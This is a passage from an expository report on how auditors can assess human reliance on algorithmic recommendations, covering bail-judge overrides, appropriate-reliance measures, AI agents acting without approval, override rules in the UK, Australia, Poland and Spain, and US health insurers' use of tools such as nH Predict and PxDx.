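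Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied the bail decisions of 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

Evaluating the overrides was difficult because nobody can see whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. A bank has the same problem with applicants it turns down. The researchers relied on defendants being assigned to judges almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone, so their defendants' records gave a good idea of what would happen if the court released more people. The researchers could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge who was simply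 more lenient than the algorithm would not count as less accurate.

They estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and that about 69% did worse than if they had picked at random which defendants to release. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%, so they were detaining many people who were safer than those they let go. The results were similar when the researchers gave more weight to serious crimes, which makes it less likely that judges were pursuing a different goal.

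The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm did not consider, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. But the two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so an auditor looking only at override rates could not have told them apart. Even the full analysis, with a sample of 37,855 cases, was usually too imprecise to rate an individual judge.

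A change in the override rate may not mean a change in quality either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same three economists found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain. The judges soon returned to normal, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. Staff who know that an auditor is watching override rates can change those rates just as easily, and a manager could even set a quota for overrides. Reviewers who met the quota by overriding at random would end up like the second office in the table. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* sensibly recommends reading correction rates alongside a review of actual cases.

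### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers have developed measures that distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Their approach compares what a person decides before seeing the advice with what she decides afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas for their two measures:

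- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which she switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her own answer.

Suppose a reviewer decides 100 claims alone and then sees the AI's recommendations. On 20 claims, she was wrong and the AI was right. She switches to the AI's answer on 15 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. On 10 claims, she was right and the AI was wrong. She keeps her answer on four of them, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. On another six claims, both were wrong and she lets the answer stand.

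Her over-reliance rate is 75%, because she accepted 12 of the AI's 16 errors. But she would have made six of those mistakes without the AI, and to avoid them she may have needed more expertise or a more complete file. In the other six cases, she gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, which better working conditions might have prevented.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adapts these measures to language models and combines them into one ratio, the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. This reviewer's ratio is 75% divided by 60%, or 1.25. A person who always followed the AI would score 1. The ratio helps separate better judgement from general caution. In the experiment, highlighting the model's uncertain passages made people resist more of its bad advice, but they also tended to follow less of its good advice. Only a disclaimer about relying on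 the model significantly improved the ratio. However, someone who ignores almost all advice can also score well, so an auditor would want to see both rates.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that a reviewer who accepts an AI's error has not necessarily over-relied on it. If an AI is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of case and the reviewer cannot spot the exceptions, following it is sensible, even though she will sometimes be wrong. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. She over-relies only if this probability is higher than it would be for a perfectly rational person with the same information.

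They then divide the cost of her mistakes in two. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. An invented example shows the difference. A reviewer and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no claims:

- In 60 routine claims, the AI is right 54 times and the reviewer six times.
- In 40 claims with a doctor's letter that the AI cannot read, the AI is right 16 times and the reviewer 24 times.

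A rational reviewer would follow the AI on the routine claims and her own judgment on the rest, and would get 78 right. If the real reviewer instead follows the AI on 80 claims chosen at random, she can expect to get 62 right. If she had followed it on all the routine claims and 20 of the others, also 80 in total, she would have got 74 right. So of the 16 decisions she loses, four come from relying on the AI too much and 12 from relying on it on the wrong claims. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining the reviewer and the AI could gain over using the better one alone, which here is eight decisions. Her employer could recover at most four decisions by telling her to override more often, but could recover far more by pointing out which files contain a doctor's letter.

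These measures are better than an override rate, but few deployers could calculate them today. They require a record of what the reviewer thought before she saw the AI's answer, and many systems show the recommendation as soon as the file opens. Asking reviewers for their own answer first would create that record. It may also reduce over-reliance, as it did under time pressure in the experiment with sick aliens. It takes more time, but an employer could do it for a random sample of files.

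Auditors have no agreed standard for measuring appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured it. Ten counted how often participants accepted right and wrong advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a method based on how strongly the AI pulls people towards or away from the right answer. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so their scores are a weak benchmark for professional claims reviewers.

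### AI agents that act without approval

Override rates and measures of appropriate reliance depend on a person accepting or rejecting an output. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, may never ask anyone to do either. For example, an insurer's agent could request a patient's records, decide the claim and send the payment before any employee looks at it. The log would contain no overrides because nobody had a chance to make one.

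An auditor can still measure how many cases the agent refers to people and whether those people have time for them. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes assessing an agent together with its human reviewers, reporting how reliable they are in combination and how much review is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a result from that work in which two systems, whose accuracy on their own differed by only 0.3 points, needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of the work to reach the same 76% reliability. With 12,000 cases, the five reviewers from the time check would have 7.7 minutes for each referred case with the first system and 10.1 with the second.

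Such a reliability figure is only as accurate as its estimate of how often the reviewers are right. *READY or Not* requires the deployer to measure this rate or state it as an assumption, and an auditor should find out which the deployer did. A deployer can also make the workload look manageable by having the agent refer fewer cases to reviewers, as a bank might cap its alerts to fit its staff.

When the agent handles cases alone, the auditor can compare the number of errors the deployer noticed with an estimate of the total. Suppose experts check a random sample of finished tasks and estimate that 400 out of 10,000 were wrong, while the deployer's records list 60 mistakes. Then at least 85% of the errors went unnoticed. The reasoning is the same as for the minimum over-reliance rate, but with errors found afterwards in place of overrides. Here too, the error rate has to come from outside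 the deployer's records.

Timing matters too, because an agent's mistakes can spread before anyone notices them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests measuring how long errors go undetected and the effects that nobody undoes. If an agent wrongly cancels a patient's cover, restoring the database entry the next day doesn't help if a hospital has already turned the patient away.

Records that staff checked the agent's work are weaker evidence than they look. The same paper describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because their generic checks could not have revealed them.

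## What do written override rules reveal?

If staff almost never override a system, they may agree with it, or their employer may have made overriding it difficult or impossible. The logs would look the same either way, but the employer's written override rule can help an auditor tell which explanation is right. The four rules below come from public agencies, which outsiders can question through freedom-of-information requests and parliamentary inquiries.

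### How to read a rule

An auditor can put five questions to any override rule:

- Who may depart from the output? It could be the employee who met the applicant, only a supervisor, or nobody.
- In which direction? Some rules let staff raise a score but not lower it.
- What justification must staff give, and do they also have to justify agreeing?
- How much time does a departure take, including forms and waiting for approval?
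- Who reviews departures, and does anyone review agreements?

The question about justification matters because many systems let staff agree with one click but require a written explanation for disagreeing. Let *p* be a reviewer's own estimate of the probability that the AI is wrong, *b* the value she places on getting the case right, and *k* what the explanation costs her in time and trouble. If she overrides, she gains *b* when the AI is wrong and loses *b* when it is right. Her average gain is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*b*, and she will override only if this is more than *k*, which means

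*p* > 1/2 + *k*/(2*b*).

If she doesn't have to explain anything, *k* is zero and she overrides whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. If the burden of explaining equals 40% of the value she places on a right answer, she overrides only when she is more than 70% sure the AI is wrong, so she accepts a recommendation that she thinks is 65% likely to be wrong. A heavier caseload makes each minute more valuable to her and raises *k*, so the rule and the quota reinforce each other. If agreeing required an equally long explanation, the burden would be the same either way and she would choose the answer she thinks is more likely to be right.

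Real people don't calculate like this, but the data-labelling experiment described earlier found the same tendency. A one-sided rule doesn't prove bad intent, because explanations help an employer find faults in the system and can discourage staff from acting on prejudice. Making overrides harder also doesn't always stop people from using them, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County showed.

### The UK's immigration enforcement tool

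The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about it, including training materials for officials. These refer to recommendations about deportations, immigration bail conditions, and cases in the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit stay there. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one.

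Privacy International concludes that the design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations. That is a reasonable reading of the incentive, but it is based on how the tool works rather than on a count of what officials did. If a few words in a text box are enough, the explanation may take almost no effort. An auditor would want to see the form, time some officials filling it in, and get the numbers of accepted and rejected recommendations.

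The Home Office gives a more modest account of the tool. It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's freedom-of-information regulator, that IPIC recommends which immigration action staff could consider next. According to the statement the ICO reproduces, this saves staff from searching for the next record and leaves them more time for casework. If this account is right, an official who accepts a recommendation about deportation may only be agreeing to open the file. The override rule then matters much less, provided the official considers the file properly. The auditor therefore has to find out what happens after the official clicks "accept".

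Outsiders can't easily check the rest. When someone requested information about the business rules that produce IPIC's recommendations, the Home Office released some of it with redactions. The ICO's decision, *Home Office* (2024), upheld the redactions under an exemption that protects the operation of immigration controls.

### Australia's aged-care assessments

When older Australians apply for publicly funded help at home, an assessor enters information about their health and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then sets their level of funding. According to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, the health department insists the IAT is a rule-based process and not AI, but staff face the same problem when they think the result is wrong.

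HelloCare reports that a departmental guide from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the result, and that the software had override buttons. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing was told the government had already decided, while preparing its 2024–25 budget, to remove this power. The restriction took effect on 1 November 2025. An auditor who relied on the May guide or the buttons would have got the rule wrong.

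The new rule is unusually well documented because the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released internal emails and talking points under freedom-of-information law. Assessors may override the IAT only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programs, such as end-of-life care. For ongoing home support they must accept its result, even if they think someone at level 3 needs level 4. The software prompts assessors for a reason for any override. The department also planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the assessors' employers through contract management. It promised to be "supportive and educational" at first, but an employer that depends on the contract might well discourage even permitted overrides.

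When the algorithm sets the wrong level of ongoing home support, the assessor has to accept it, even if she disagrees. The over-reliance rate is therefore 100% by design, except for mistakes in the assessment that staff can ask the department to correct.

Nobody has established how often it does so. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had over 150 examples of incorrect results. These are a reason to investigate, but an error rate can't be calculated from a collection of complaints, and providers have a financial interest in higher funding levels.

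In its talking points, the department defends the restriction as a way to give people with similar needs the same funding. It also cites the legal rules for each funding level, which it reads as leaving no room for a different result. An older person who disagrees can ask for a review within 28 days, but the person who must object may be frail and knows less about the system than the assessor does. The reviewer is presumably bound by the same criteria, and so may be able to correct the information entered but not how the algorithm weighs it.

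Several inquiries in 2026 disagreed with the department. The Senate passed a bill, opposed by the governing Labor party, to let assessors override the IAT when it understates someone's needs or priority. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the aged care minister then promised a different form of human oversight. In October the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests.

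The department only noted that recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. A Senate committee was still calling for legislation in late November (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*).

### Poland's job centres

Poland's advisers could change the category that the profiling program assigned, a power that Australia's assessors lack, but their working conditions discouraged them from using it.

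The program relied partly on an interview in which the adviser entered answers into a computer. Some questions that sounded open had fixed answers. The one about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22, according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. Each answer earned a score from 0 to 8, and the total determined the category. An adviser reluctant to override the program openly could perhaps have got the result she wanted by choosing a different answer, and the log would then show that she agreed with the program. The same could happen in Australia, where assessors can't change the result but still enter the information behind it.

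HIIG reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. An auditor can't tell from these figures how often advisers changed the program's choice. That would require each person's original and final categories.

Outsiders learned about the system from the labour offices themselves, after the digital-rights group Fundacja Panoptykon collected statistics from 100 offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. The group recommended letting people appeal against their category. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*, an academic study of the program, suggests that such systems can go unnoticed for so long because they look like purely technical devices. The government eventually gave up the program rather than repair its override rule. Job centres stopped using it in 2019, after what GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and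 human rights, calls a successful human rights intervention.

### Spain's domestic violence risk scores

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner, a police officer fills in a form about the attacks, the aggressor and her own circumstances. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a version with 39 items. The VioGén algorithm then assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" (negligible) to "extreme". Women rated "medium" or higher have a right to police protection. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

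This one-way rule makes the officers' 95% agreement rate even harder to interpret than an ordinary agreement rate. Officers who think a score is too high cannot lower it, so the 95% includes cases where they disagreed but had no way to record it. It also includes any women already at the top level, whose scores officers could not raise. A more useful figure would be the share of "negligible" and "low" scores that officers raise to "medium", because that change gives a woman the right to protection.

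Some women given those low scores were later harmed again or killed. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), about 14% of women scored as low risk and 8% of those scored as negligible reported being harmed again. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 had been scored as low or negligible risk. Those 55 scores were not necessarily unreasonable. A low risk is not zero, and if most women get low scores, many of the killings will be among them even when the tool ranks people well. To decide whether officers should have stepped in, an auditor would have to read the files for warning signs available at the time.

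An audit from outside the government made the 95% figure public, and officials have since given a similar one. Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, had offered the interior ministry a free and confidential internal audit several times since 2018. The ministry welcomed the idea but did not act on it, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas then worked with a women's foundation to reverse-engineer the system and interview women who had used it. The audit also found that officers raised scores even less often when they felt overworked, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. That fits some of the experiments on time pressure, but the audit's sample of victims and lawyers was not representative.

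Professor López-Ossorio defended the system to ABC News, saying that officers with a lot of experience using it tend to trust its result, and that it reduces the bias in their own judgement.

### What documents alone would catch

An auditor who read only the current written rules would notice Australia's ban on changing home-support levels and Spain's ban on lowering risk scores. She would also see that the Home Office asks for an explanation only when officials disagree, but she could not tell how much this affects them. She would probably have approved Poland's rule, and she might have approved Spain's because it lets officers correct the more dangerous kind of error.

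Where a rule permits overrides, the auditor needs other records to see whether staff make them. A ban on overrides is clear, but it leaves no disagreements in the logs to study, and the formula relating override rates to errors gives the same result for an excellent tool as for a poor one. In Australia's case, it is a separate legal question whether an assessor with no power to change a result counts as a human reviewer.

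### When is a strict rule justified?

The studies of hiring managers and bail judges suggest that a ban on overrides can be the better policy. Discretion can also be unfair even when it is accurate on average, because two people with the same needs may get different results from different officials. Even Eticas, which wants more human oversight of VioGén, warns that officers without clear instructions on when to intervene can reintroduce bias.

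The argument for a strict rule is stronger when total funding for home care is fixed, because each upgrade leaves less for everyone else, and an assessor who has just met a frail applicant has little reason to think about others in the queue. The same concern applies to the Senate's bill, which is meant for cases where the IAT has set someone's needs or priority too low. But a strict rule can also be a quiet way to save money. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) accepts that the IAT is meant to make assessments consistent, but argues that many features of the home-care program also ration access and limit spending. The ban emerged from budget preparations, which is consistent with a cost-saving motive but does not prove one.

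An agency that wants to forbid overrides should be able to show that its tool makes fewer serious errors alone than when staff can correct it. Australia's department didn't have that evidence. It had data from 22,002 assessments in a 2023 trial, and the consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed whether the data were fit for building the algorithm. Taylor Fry expressly left open whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. The Ombudsman later noted that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool. According to the Busselton-Dunsborough Times' *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, no outside professional had audited the actual results.

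The department could get better evidence without lifting the ban. Assessors could record the level they would have chosen, with no effect on funding, and independent clinicians could judge a random sample of the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the algorithm. If the clinicians sided with the algorithm in 700 of 1,000 disagreements and with the assessors in the other 300, letting assessors override the algorithm freely would add a net 400 errors. The ban would be defensible for most people, but if most of the 300 cases involved dementia, for example, the department should allow overrides in those cases. Clinicians would also need to review some of the agreements, because the assessor and the algorithm can both be wrong.

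The agency should also give the same files to several assessors. Its argument about consistency is strong if they often choose different levels for the same person, and weak if they nearly always agree with one another but not with the algorithm. The government has commissioned an independent review of the algorithms, due in the first half of 2027, which could run both tests.

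## What did health insurers' internal records show?

Reporters, senators and a federal court have obtained or demanded internal records from US health insurers, so this industry provides the fullest test of whether harmful reliance on AI leaves evidence behind. Under prior authorisation, an insurer must agree to pay for treatment before the patient receives it. Post-acute care is the nursing or rehabilitation that people may need after a hospital stay, for example in a skilled nursing facility.

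Most of the records concern Medicare Advantage plans, especially those of UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer.

### The 1% target

naviHealth manages post-acute care for several insurers, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. Its nH Predict tool uses the records of similar past patients to estimate how long someone will stay in a skilled nursing facility. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, the tool also estimates how much therapy she will need, how far she will recover and where similar patients went next.

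In a case made well known by the health news site STAT, the algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, according to the story listed on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

STAT later reported that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. The series' entry for the Online Journalism Awards describes employees under pressure to follow the predictions almost exactly or risk being fired. Former employees said they risked discipline even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide.

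The entry calls this an "overall" target, which would be less rigid than a limit on each stay. Suppose an employee has 100 patients, each predicted to stay 16.6 days. The total is 1,660 days, and 1% of that is about 17 days. She could let 17 patients stay one extra day each, or one patient stay 17 extra days, before she missed the target. If the target applied to each patient separately, each could stay only about four hours longer than predicted.

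Either version is a target for agreement with the AI. It is good evidence that staff were under pressure, but it doesn't show how many patients lost care they needed. If the predictions were right on average, careful staff under no pressure might also finish the year within 1%, because long stays would offset short ones. An auditor could separate the two explanations by looking at individual stays. If actual stays differed from the prediction by several days in either direction before the target began, and hardly at all afterwards, staff were probably following the prediction.

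UnitedHealth responds that doctors decide whether to refuse care, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. It says in its filing that naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, and about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. According to the filing, coordinators may approve care but not refuse it, and they refer a case to a medical director when they can't establish that care is medically necessary.

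Even on this account, the tool affects the process, because coordinators use it to plan discharges and to help choose when to check whether a patient still qualifies. A coordinator worried about her target could therefore refer a patient to a doctor as the predicted date approached. The patient would be safe if the doctor examined the case properly and approved more days. To find out whether that happened, an auditor would need to know how many referrals each doctor received, how long the doctor spent on them and how often the doctor kept the patient in care.

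### What the Senate's documents showed

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on the largest collection of insurers' documents. The staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance arm), Humana and CVS. They had also asked how many requests each worker handled and how the companies evaluated and promoted workers, which a deployer audit would also cover. But the main findings are based on refusal rates, committee minutes, emails and training materials.

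UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of prior authorisation requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the rate rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all types of care rose only slightly, from 7.3% to 7.6%.

The company was automating parts of the work during the same years, and in early 2021 it tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. According to an internal committee's minutes, the tests produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning a higher rate of refusals. The minutes attribute the increase to reviewers finding evidence against requests that the original review had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

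In April 2021 the same committee approved Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, software that points doctors and nurses to important evidence in a file. In testing, the software had cut the time per request by six to ten minutes. When members asked whether it might bias reviewers, staff told them that the doctor or nurse was responsible for verifying the evidence. That is weak reassurance, since telling pilots they were accountable did not significantly improve their checking.

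A note in the Senate report makes clear that these minutes don't show the first model replacing clinicians in deciding refusals. Clinicians who used it refused more requests, and they may have been catching real problems or deferring to the software. The company could have found out which by asking doctors who didn't know what the software had found to review the additional refusals. The minutes quoted in the report record only that the company "validated" the increase.

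### Why the timing doesn't prove the cause

The refusals rose as the automation spread, but there are several reasons not to conclude that one caused the other.

nH Predict can't explain the whole rise. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rates went up for all three types of post-acute facility that the subcommittee examined, including inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for those two, and its opponents in court offered no evidence that it does. Other software, new instructions to staff or a general effort to cut costs could have raised all three rates.

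The Senate's rates also count refusals to admit people to a facility, whereas the 1% target concerned how long people stayed. However, a January 2022 presentation described a coordinator using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. But the company said in a court filing that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorisation "since May 2023", which suggests that they used it before then.

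Even naviHealth's starting date is unclear. UnitedHealth says naviHealth began working for its Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, while the Senate report treats 2022 as naviHealth's first full year of managing admissions to skilled nursing facilities. Both could be right if naviHealth handled existing stays before it took over admissions. An auditor comparing refusals before and after naviHealth's arrival will get different results depending on which date they use.

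Humana's records suggest that an insurer can raise refusals through training alone. Its refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after sessions that taught reviewers how to assess such requests and explain refusals. One presentation stressed that these hospitals were a "high-cost intervention". The subcommittee had no evidence of how much Humana used AI to refuse requests. Some of the increase may also have come from Humana reinstating prior authorisation requirements it had relaxed during the pandemic.

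An insurer's refusal rate may reveal little about its intentions. CVS's rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable, but the number of requests it put through prior authorisation rose by 57.5% between 2019 and 2022, while enrolment grew by about 40%. CVS also introduced an AI program to reduce spending at skilled nursing facilities. It first expected to save about $4 million a year, but within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save over $77 million in three years. Reviewers could see notes showing what some of CVS's predictive tools recommended, though CVS said it had not directed them to read the notes. CVS also said the Senate report significantly misrepresented its use of prior authorisation (Axios, 2024).

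These documents are strong evidence that the companies knew refusals saved money, but much weaker evidence that reviewers deferred to AI. The Senate report cites STAT's reporting, rather than a document the subcommittee obtained, on the performance goals that required UnitedHealthcare's reviewers to follow an algorithm, so an auditor shouldn't count it as independent confirmation of the 1% target. The subcommittee called the data "troubling regardless" of whether people or predictive technology had made the decisions.

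In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss using machine learning to identify refusals that patients were likely to appeal. Their stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. Such a project could make future appeal results harder to interpret. If an insurer corrects only the refusals it expects patients to contest, fewer appeals will succeed, even though patients who never appeal are no better off.

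### The July 2026 letters

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, wrote to the three insurers on 14 July 2026. They argued that new figures from the health department's watchdog showed little improvement. UnitedHealthcare refused 12.9% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, compared with 12.6% in 2022. That difference is small, especially since one figure covers a single month and the other a full year. The senators' letter to Humana reports a larger increase, from 6.3% to 13.5%, which is harder to dismiss.

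The senators' letter to CVS states in one place that the company refused 80% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and in another that it refused 50.7% in June 2024. The letter does not explain the difference.

A comparison between insurers is more informative than the small change at UnitedHealthcare. naviHealth's refusal rate for nursing home residents who needed admission to a skilled nursing facility was nearly 50% higher than that of other Medicare Advantage insurers. The requests were of the same kind, though naviHealth's patients may have been different. An auditor could go further by having doctors re-decide a sample of files from both groups.

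In their letters, the senators ask the insurers how many requests they receive and how many employees, contractors and doctors evaluate them. If the senators also had the reviewers' working hours, they could estimate the average time per case. They also ask how many notices the insurers sent to end nursing home coverage, how long patients had stayed by then, and how soon patients who won an appeal received another notice. Those answers would fill an important gap, because the 2024 report's refusal rates left out decisions to end a stay. The senators also want copies of any policy adopted since October 2025 to stop predictive technologies from "unduly influencing" clinicians, but they don't specifically ask for pay plans, performance targets or review times.

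The deadline was 28 July. Ross and Herman (2026) reported in *Medicare Advantage insurers face new bipartisan scrutiny over AI and care denials* that CVS promised to respond and that Humana did not immediately comment. A UnitedHealth spokesperson said the watchdog had taken a "narrow and incomplete" view. The spokesperson also said that UnitedHealthcare approves the vast majority of post-acute requests and does "not use AI to deny care". That last statement does not address whether AI influences the people who deny care.

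### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a system called PxDx. The doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. PxDx compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and picks out combinations that don't meet Cigna's rules for payment.

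At that speed, 300,000 claims take about 100 hours of doctors' time. If a proper check takes at least one minute, the doctors could have properly checked at most 2% of the claims in that time. The figure is strong evidence that doctors did not individually review most of these refusals. It may not reflect how fast anyone read, because a doctor who signs off a large batch with one click will have a tiny average time per claim.

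The figure doesn't show that the refusals were wrong. If a health plan excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, software can apply that rule correctly without a doctor. But the claim may contain the wrong diagnosis code, or the patient may have a condition that the code doesn't capture. An auditor would need to re-review a sample of the claims to measure those errors.

Cigna has said that PxDx is simple sorting software rather than AI, and that it reviews claims after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. Those are reasonable answers to the charge that an AI stopped people from getting treatment, but they don't explain how a doctor could exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds. A patient whose insurer refuses a claim after treatment may still have to pay the bill.

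Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). The case was still pending in January 2026, when *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) listed it alongside similar suits against UnitedHealth and Humana.

### What the Lokken court ordered UnitedHealth to produce

The suit against UnitedHealth has produced the clearest ruling on access to staffing and performance records. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. UnitedHealth denies this. The plaintiffs want to represent a nationwide class of Medicare Advantage members.

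The plaintiffs' most quoted allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Social media posts were presenting it as breaking news almost three years later (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). The figure comes from refusals that patients appealed, so it can't be the error rate for all refusals. It also doesn't directly measure the tool's accuracy, because nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need, while an appeal decides whether the insurer must pay.

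In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. It allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth wrote in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the remaining question is whether they did.

UnitedHealth argued that this made the case narrow and most of the requested records irrelevant. The plaintiffs replied that they needed to see how policies and working practices had changed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, gave each side part of what it wanted and gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply.

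| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Policies, procedures and staff training for skilled nursing claims since January 2017, and documents discussing nH Predict | Policies for the two types of facility where it doesn't use nH Predict, and documents analysing compliance with general medical standards |
| The tool | Documents on its design, purpose, approval and use, and the names of those involved | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
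| Performance, pay and discipline | Records since November 2017 for care coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records for all other naviHealth employees |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings from those claims | General data on company value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Documents on government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Documents on internal investigations of its other algorithms and AI tools |
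| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | |
| Staff | Names and contact details of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients, and names of those who trained staff on nH Predict | Names of the thousands of others involved in such decisions |

The parties disputed whether coordinators' performance targets and pay mattered, given that only doctors refuse care. The plaintiffs asked how naviHealth evaluated employees, set bonuses and used measures such as length of stay, and whether it disciplined people who fell short. UnitedHealth offered the criteria it used to evaluate certain medical directors, and documents showing that their pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or refused. It argued that coordinators' targets could not show whether doctors relied on the tool.

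The plaintiffs objected that this left out the staff who deal with patients. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins agreed, calling the coordinators' records "directly relevant". Those records matter because a medical director could receive no bonus for refusals and still work on cases selected by coordinators who have to keep stays close to a prediction, which documents about refusal bonuses would not show.

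UnitedHealth also raised concerns about privacy and cost. It said disciplinary records were spread across at least three databases, that someone would have to open each file by hand, and that the files did not include managers' notes. An employee's file might therefore not show why she lost her job. Auditors might find no record of discipline for missing the 1% target even if managers had regularly threatened it. Interviews would be a better way to find out about such threats.

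UnitedHealth wanted to exclude all records from before July 2019, when it says it first used nH Predict for these plans. Judge Elkins ruled that changes in incentives, discipline, evaluations and refusals before and after that date were relevant. The earlier records give the plaintiffs a baseline, which the public evidence on the 1% target lacks.

The order gives the plaintiffs much of what a deployer audit would need, because they will learn how UnitedHealth instructed and evaluated staff. They can't inspect the tool's code or data, so they will have little of the evidence needed for a model audit. They could try to estimate errors from a random sample of patients' files. UnitedHealth said in February that it had offered such a sample and received no reply. The court doesn't have to decide whether each refusal was medically right, because it dismissed the claims that would have required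 this. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that doctors didn't really make the decisions, and the public might still not know how many refusals were wrong.

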